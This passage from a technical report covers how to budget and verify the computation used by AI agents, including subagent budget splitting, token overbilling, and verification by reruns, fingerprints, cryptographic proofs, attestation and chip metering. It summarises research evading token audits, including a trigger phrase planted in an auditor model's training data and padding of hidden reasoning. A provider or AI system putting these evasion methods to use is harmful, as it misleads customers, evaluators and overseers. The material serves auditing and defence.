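Moving the boundary from the lead agent to the harness quadruples the token count, FLOPs and cost. Including the script then multiplies the FLOPs by 65 and the cost by 6 but leaves the token count unchanged. These differences are larger than most of those caused by tokenizers, model size or loops.

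The narrowest boundary is suitable for comparing models only if they all have the same tools and machines and none can start subagents. For most evaluations, the harness is the practical place to count model calls, since every call passes through it. The evaluator can then set a separate limit on processor-hours, or give each agent a fixed machine and a deadline, as *Agent in a Bottle* does. A buyer or an overseer who wants to know the total resources behind a result needs to count everything the task used, including charges from other companies.

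Even the widest boundary leaves out some computation, and a reasonable rule is to count only the work that the task itself causes. A search engine, for example, builds its index before the agent sends a query, and no evaluator could divide that work among all the queries the index will ever answer. For an outside service, evaluators can usually see only the number of calls and the fees.

The budget also needs to define when counting starts and stops. A program may keep running after the agent has submitted its answer, so counting should continue until the last program or subagent has finished. Recurring work needs a cap per day as well as per run. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, software rather than a user started 35.8 percent of tasks. Many of these were repeats of the same job, and the typical repeat belonged to a job that ran every 5.5 minutes. At that rate a job runs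 about 262 times a day, so a cap of 100,000 tokens per task would allow 26 million tokens a day.

### Passing a budget down to subagents

Zheng and colleagues record a subagent as a separate task with a link to the one that called it. If a harness capped each task at 1 million tokens, a lead agent and its four subagents could use 5 million in total. If each subagent then started four more, the total could reach 21 million.

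To prevent this, every subagent's allowance has to come out of its parent's. For each agent, the rule is

u + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k ≤ g,

where g is the agent's own allowance, u is what it uses itself, and g₁ to g_k are the amounts it gives to its subagents. When the inequalities for all the agents are added together, every amount given to a subagent appears once on each side and cancels. What remains is that the total use can't exceed the lead agent's allowance, however many levels of subagents there are.

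Suppose the lead agent has 1 million tokens, keeps 200,000 and gives 200,000 to each of four subagents. One subagent passes 50,000 to a helper and keeps 150,000. Another finishes after using 120,000 and returns the remaining 80,000, which the lead agent can use or reassign. The total budget stays at 1 million.

Tran and Kiela divided a budget B equally among k workers, so each received B/k. They kept the planning and answer-combining agents close to budget-neutral where they could, so the parts added up only approximately to B. Equal budgets also didn't guarantee equal use. A single call to Gemini 2.5 tended to show much less reasoning than its budget allowed, whereas several calls with the same total budget showed more. An evaluator should therefore add up the tokens the agents used as well as the tokens they were allocated.

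The alternative is a shared pool that all agents draw on. Yang and colleagues, for example, apply one token limit to the sum of all calls. Tokens left over when a subagent finishes early remain available to the others, but one subagent can use up the whole pool before the others have started. If 10,000 tokens remain and two subagents start parallel calls of up to 10,000 each, they can also exceed the limit by 10,000. The harness prevents this by reserving the maximum length of each call from the pool before the call starts and returning the unused part afterwards.

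A harness can divide dollars and processor-hours among subagents in the same way as tokens. When subagents run on different models under a FLOP budget, the harness should first weight their token allowances by model size. Elapsed time is different because four subagents that run at once can all use the same hour, so giving each of them 15 minutes would waste most of it. The harness should instead give every subagent the lead agent's deadline, or a slightly earlier one that leaves time to combine the reports, and limit their work with tokens, money or processor-hours.

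## Whether an outsider can check how much computation was used

A harness that divides a budget among subagents still has to rely on the provider's usage report for the size of each call. For a reasoning model, this report usually lists the number of input, output and reasoning tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 2,624 reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but can't read. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so an outsider may be unable to recount most of the total.

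A regulator or evaluator who buys access as an ordinary customer sees the same numbers as other customers. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, logs are the best evidence that companies can show an auditor today, and customers have to switch them on in Amazon Bedrock, a service for calling models. If the reported token counts are wrong, a log of them will be wrong too.

### Why a reported count might be wrong

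A provider that charges by the token earns more by reporting more tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider bills for four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus".

If the provider has to publish the model's probabilities for each token, a customer can object to a split that the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can find it quickly for every text. But a dishonest provider can overreport tokens without finding the longest split. The researchers describe a simple procedure that splits some tokens further, uses one forward pass to check whether the model could have produced the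 result, and reports the true count if it could not.

They tested this on 600 prompts with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters. The overcharge reached 11.2 percent when the model could choose among the most likely tokens that together held 99 percent of the probability, but only 0.28 percent when the limit was 90 percent. The procedure worked at settings that make output unusually random, such as those common in creative writing. The paper also proves that, among prices that add up token by token, only prices based on characters remove the incentive to misreport how text was split into tokens. Such a price doesn't help with hidden reasoning, and neither does a cap in characters.

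These experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, not that any company does it. A developer who wants a good score under a token cap can instead gain by reporting fewer tokens than the model used, and the revenue lost on one benchmark is trivial. Most of the research addresses overcharging, so it is less informative about this kind of underreporting.

### Audits of hidden reasoning

CoIn relies on a trusted auditor to check hidden reasoning without reading most of it:

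1. The provider cuts the reasoning into blocks. It turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a model the auditor has chosen.
2. The provider computes a hash for each token, a short code that changes if the data changes. It combines the hashes in pairs until one code remains and sends that code to the auditor. After this, it can't alter the tokens without changing the code.
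3. The auditor asks for the embeddings of random tokens and checks that they lead to the same final code.
4. Small neural networks score whether the tokens fit their block and the block fits the answer, in order to catch filler.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, CoIn detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated token counts, but only 40.1 percent when a tenth of the tokens were fake.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then evaded CoIn and two other audits in *Token Inflation*. One, PALACE, from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens*, estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The other, a statistical test from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), compares reported token counts with expected ones when the reasoning is visible. In the 2025 paper, about 70 queries had been enough to identify a dishonest provider.

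| Audit | How the researchers evaded it | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | added repeated copies of the genuine reasoning | 1,469% |
| PALACE | planted a trigger phrase in the data used to train the auditor's model | 247% |
| Statistical test | over-reported every tenth response by 10,000 tokens and under-reported the others by 41 | 51% |

The first of these would turn a bill of $100 into one of $1,569. For PALACE, the figure is the rise in the auditor's estimate, so the provider could overcharge by up to that much. Making CoIn reject duplicate blocks didn't stop the attack. The researchers added a few tokens to each copy, and one version of the attack still inflated counts by 537 percent. Choosing the scoring networks only after the provider had submitted its code worked better, reducing the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73 percent to at most 28 percent.

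Hoque and colleagues attribute all three failures to the provider's control of the evidence. Under-reporting would probably be even easier to hide from CoIn, because if a provider left out half of the genuine blocks, the rest would still fit the answer.

### Three claims to check

An outsider may want to verify any of these claims about a task:

- **Origin:** a particular model produced this output from this prompt.
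- **Amount:** the run took this many tokens or operations.
- **Completeness:** nothing else ran for the task.

To check an inference budget, an outsider must verify how much computation was used and that the reported total includes all of it. Most verification methods were designed to prove which model produced an output, usually to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model.

### Rerunning outputs on a trusted copy

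A verifier with the same weights could run the prompt again and compare the outputs. But tiny rounding differences, which depend on the chips and on the other requests in the batch, can change one token, after which the two texts diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token. *EigenAI* (2026) removes these differences, so that runs carried out as claimed match bit for bit and any mismatch settles a dispute, but this requires tight control over hardware and software.

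DiFR tolerates the differences. The provider and verifier first agree on the random seed that determines how the model picks among likely tokens. The provider then runs the task as usual and sends the verifier the output tokens. The verifier runs the prompt and output through its own copy of the model in a single prefill pass. At each position, it finds the token the copy would have chosen and measures how far below it the provider's token scores. Since the copy always continues from the provider's text, one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

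Over 98 percent of tokens match when both sides are honest. With 300 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the test almost always detected a model secretly quantized to 4 bits. Smaller changes, such as a less precise KV cache, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The test was weaker on a mixture-of-experts model when honest providers used different kinds of chips, and its standard score couldn't reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting in that case. The test adds no work for the provider, and the verifier's prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as the original run generated them.

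This method also verifies the amount of computation if the verifier receives the hidden reasoning, because the verifier can then count the tokens and calculate the design FLOPs from the model's architecture. It works today for open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to give the model's weights to someone the outsider trusts.

### Fingerprints of internal activations

A provider can also record some of the model's internal values during the run. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) take the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer once every 32 tokens and pack them into 258 bytes. A verifier runs its own copy of the model over the finished text, computes the same values and checks whether they are close enough to the recorded ones.

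The recording adds 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model. At most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size across honest runs on different hardware and software, while at least 67 differed after changes to the prompt. With a threshold of 38, the test made no errors in these experiments, which also included substituted models. Ong and colleagues warn that the margin is small when a provider uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens.

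Fingerprints are weaker evidence of origin than this accuracy suggests, because they show that the model processed the text but not that it wrote it. A provider could generate an answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once to obtain valid fingerprints. It could also pad the hidden reasoning with copied text and run the large model over that. Reading a token takes about as many FLOPs as writing one, so a fingerprint is still evidence that the large model performed a minimum number of operations, even if those operations didn't produce the answer.

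### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets an outsider check which model produced an output without having the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each response, it can supply a proof that the committed model computed the output. Anyone can check the proof, and faking one is practically impossible if the cryptography is sound.

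The obstacle has been the time a proof takes. An early system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. Ong and colleagues calculate that at that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. *Sable* (2026) reduces proving time per parameter and token by a factor of 40 to 64, partly through faster hardware, but it doesn't keep the weights secret, so it suits open-weight models.

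In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving inference by large mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds.

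Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, while providers serve a floating-point version. The two can diverge on long texts, so an honest provider may be unable to prove its own output. Song's alternative checks random samples of the computation that the provider ran. Its guarantee is looser, since at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

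A much faster approach gives up the cryptographic guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds and verifies it in 12.4 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. The method relies on an assumption about how easily honest and dishonest runs can be told apart by their internal values.

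### Signed statements from the hardware

Confidential-computing chips run software in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. A customer compares the hash with that of an approved program and checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate.

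Attestation adds about 20 percent overhead on an H100, far less than cryptographic proofs, according to figures cited in *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It has no statistical error rate, but it fails completely if someone extracts the chip's key or finds a flaw in its protection. According to noze, NVIDIA's documentation lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" among the threats the H100's protection does not cover. This matters because the provider being checked usually has physical access to the machine. Song adds that the method depends on particular NVIDIA chips and doesn't extend to Google's or Amazon's.

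What the attestation establishes about the amount of computation depends on the approved program. Hoque and colleagues point out that if the protected area contains only a token counter, the provider can feed it fabricated reasoning and receive a valid receipt. To prevent this, the model itself has to run inside the protected area.

### How far each method goes

| Method | Origin | Amount | Completeness |
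|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on a trusted copy | yes, from enough tokens | tokens and design FLOPs | no |
| Activation fingerprints | shows only that the model processed the text | minimum FLOPs | no |
| Cryptographic proof | yes | tokens, if the proof covers hidden reasoning | no |
| Attestation of the whole model | yes, if the hardware is secure | whatever the approved program records | only for work on the attested machine |

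A proof that protects trade secrets can also hide what an outsider needs to calculate FLOPs. *FlashProve-Next* conceals the number and width of the layers, the arrangement of experts and the number format. An outsider could verify a count of 100,000 tokens without learning whether each took 16 billion FLOPs or 140 billion. In principle, a provider could prove that the total FLOPs, calculated from the hidden design and the token count, stay below a published cap without revealing the model's size or the number of loops. Such a proof would suit a FLOP budget well, but these systems weren't built to provide it.

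### Why completeness is the hardest claim

If a developer runs a task 60 times and submits only the best run with a valid proof, everything in the proof is true, but it doesn't show the other 59 runs. It could also omit a second model that planned the solution or a tool that did most of the work. Song writes that the proof is "not about which GPU executed what". To confirm that all the computation has been counted, the verifier has to account for every machine that could have helped.

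Signed records can let an outsider check part of the usage. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a billing protocol for agents whose calls pass through a broker that chooses the provider. The user first signs a policy, such as a limit of two calls to a named model. For each call, the harness and broker both sign a record when the request passes between them, and the broker and provider do the same. An auditor then matches every call the provider accepted with exactly one receipt. If the broker leaves a call off the bill, the provider can expose the omission by submitting its copy of the record.

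TokenProv has low overhead, taking 54 to 66 milliseconds per request and keeping throughput between 94 and 107 percent of the normal rate. It also rejected all 1,600 dishonest queries in the researchers' tests. But its guarantee covers only calls for which someone has submitted a signed record. If the companies involved agree not to submit one, the auditor has no record to match.

It is easiest to check that a reported amount of computation leaves nothing out when an evaluator runs an open-weight model on its own isolated machine, because no other computer can contribute. For a hosted model, the evaluator could encrypt the task so that only an attested machine, one whose chip certifies which program it is running, can read it. The provider's other machines then couldn't work on the task unless the attested program passed it to them, and an auditor could inspect that program in advance. The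 evaluator would still be relying on the chip to resist tampering by its owner.

### Meters on chips and in data centres

Regulators could instead measure the hardware's capacity and check that the declared work accounts for all of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. A data-centre operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work and compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the chips could not have run a large undeclared job.

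In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe technical ways to gather the evidence. Security features in the chips could log their activity. Network taps could intercept data moving between chips, and inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Power meters could show how much the chips were doing in total. The researchers also suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need less new technology. They expect that a determined state could circumvent the chip features, taps and meters until research on them makes substantial progress.

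Other proposals add a separate secure processor to each AI chip or server. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), this processor issues receipts for the work done, and the FLOPs on the receipts should add up to the data centre's capacity. It could also confirm that some chips were idle. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that the processor could check declared work by recomputing random parts of the results. The operator of a mixture-of-experts model would have to declare each operation as it happens, because the router chooses experts as the model runs. Aguirre's proposed licensed chips would go further and stop after a set amount of work.

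Declared and executed operations also differ for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives the example of a training run declared as 10^25 FLOPs that took 1.5 × 10^25 because the chips recomputed some results to save memory. The gap can be much larger in inference, where caching and rejected drafts changed the FLOPs of the 50-call agent by a factor of about 41.

Such records can rarely be tied to a single task. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months. At rated peak, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOPs in a month. A 1 percent error in measuring that total would equal the computation used by 18 million tasks the size of the running example, at 1.4 × 10^16 FLOPs each. Finer measurements wouldn't solve the problem on a shared server, because a power meter gives one reading for the whole batch.

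A task that runs on its own chips can be metered separately. The number of chips and the elapsed time then give the loose upper bound on arithmetic described earlier, but an outsider would also need a network record showing that no other machine did part of the work.

### What an outsider can check in each unit

| Unit | Without the provider's help | Only with the provider's help |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | visible text, if the tokenizer is public | hidden reasoning and cached input |
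| FLOPs | an estimate for open-weight models | model size, loops and hidden tokens of closed models |
| Time | elapsed time | number of chips and parallel attempts |
| Dollars | the amount charged | whether the billed work took place, and any unbilled work |

The units that are easiest to check are the least informative about computation. Anyone can verify that a task took an hour, but that hour could contain one attempt or 60. A bill records spending just as reliably, but the provider calculates it from the token count that the outsider wanted to check. A developer can also run extra attempts without billing anyone. FLOPs measure the arithmetic most directly, but an outsider can check almost nothing about them for a closed model.

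An outsider can use elapsed time to roughly check a reported token count. By Erdil's formula, a dense 70-billion-parameter model generates at most about 235 tokens per second on H100s, so a chain of 100,000 tokens takes at least seven minutes. If a provider reports that many after one minute, the count may be inflated, but the provider may instead have run several chains at once or used speculative decoding or faster chips. The check can't detect under-reporting, because a slow server could also explain a long wait.

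### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Proving a response takes 70 to 95 times as much work as prefill, so proving every response would be impractical for most services. If a provider instead proves a random one in a thousand, at 80 times the work of prefill, the proofs add 8 percent to its prefill work. In *IMMACULATE*, the auditor sends queries that look like those of ordinary customers and asks for proofs only afterwards. Guo and colleagues calculate that if a provider cheats on 10 percent of queries, about 3,000 audited queries would expose it with 95 percent probability, even if a check catches only 1 percent of the bad responses. Their prototype lowered throughput by about 1 percent.

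This works against a service that cheats routinely but not against a developer who cheats on one benchmark. To catch the developer, an evaluator has to sample within the benchmark run. If an agent makes 50 calls and the evaluator checks five at random, the evaluator has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false report when half the calls are false, but only a 10 percent chance when only one is. Sampling within a single call has the same weakness. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves five random sections of a small model's computation, plus the two ends, in 22 percent of the time needed for all 47 sections. A provider that falsified one of the middle sections would have an eight in nine chance of escaping detection. Full proofs may be worth the money for a published record score. TokenProv lets a provider save the necessary data during the run and produce the proofs only if someone requests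 an audit.

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Sun and colleagues note that competitors could train their own models on exposed reasoning, and published weights can't be taken back. A zero-knowledge proof can verify a developer's claim without revealing anything else, but producing one takes a lot of computation. With less computation, a trusted auditor could inspect the weights and hidden reasoning and publish only the result. The public would have to trust the auditor, but that is easier than trusting the company whose score is at stake.

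Checking real customers' tasks also raises privacy problems, because a verifier that reruns an output needs the prompt. Auditors can avoid this by sending their own queries, and benchmark tasks rarely contain personal data. Monitoring whole data centres is harder to limit in this way. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They propose restricting it to large-scale computing, analysing the data confidentially and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Privacy is another reason not to use data-centre monitoring for individual tasks, since records detailed enough to identify one task could also reveal what a customer was doing.
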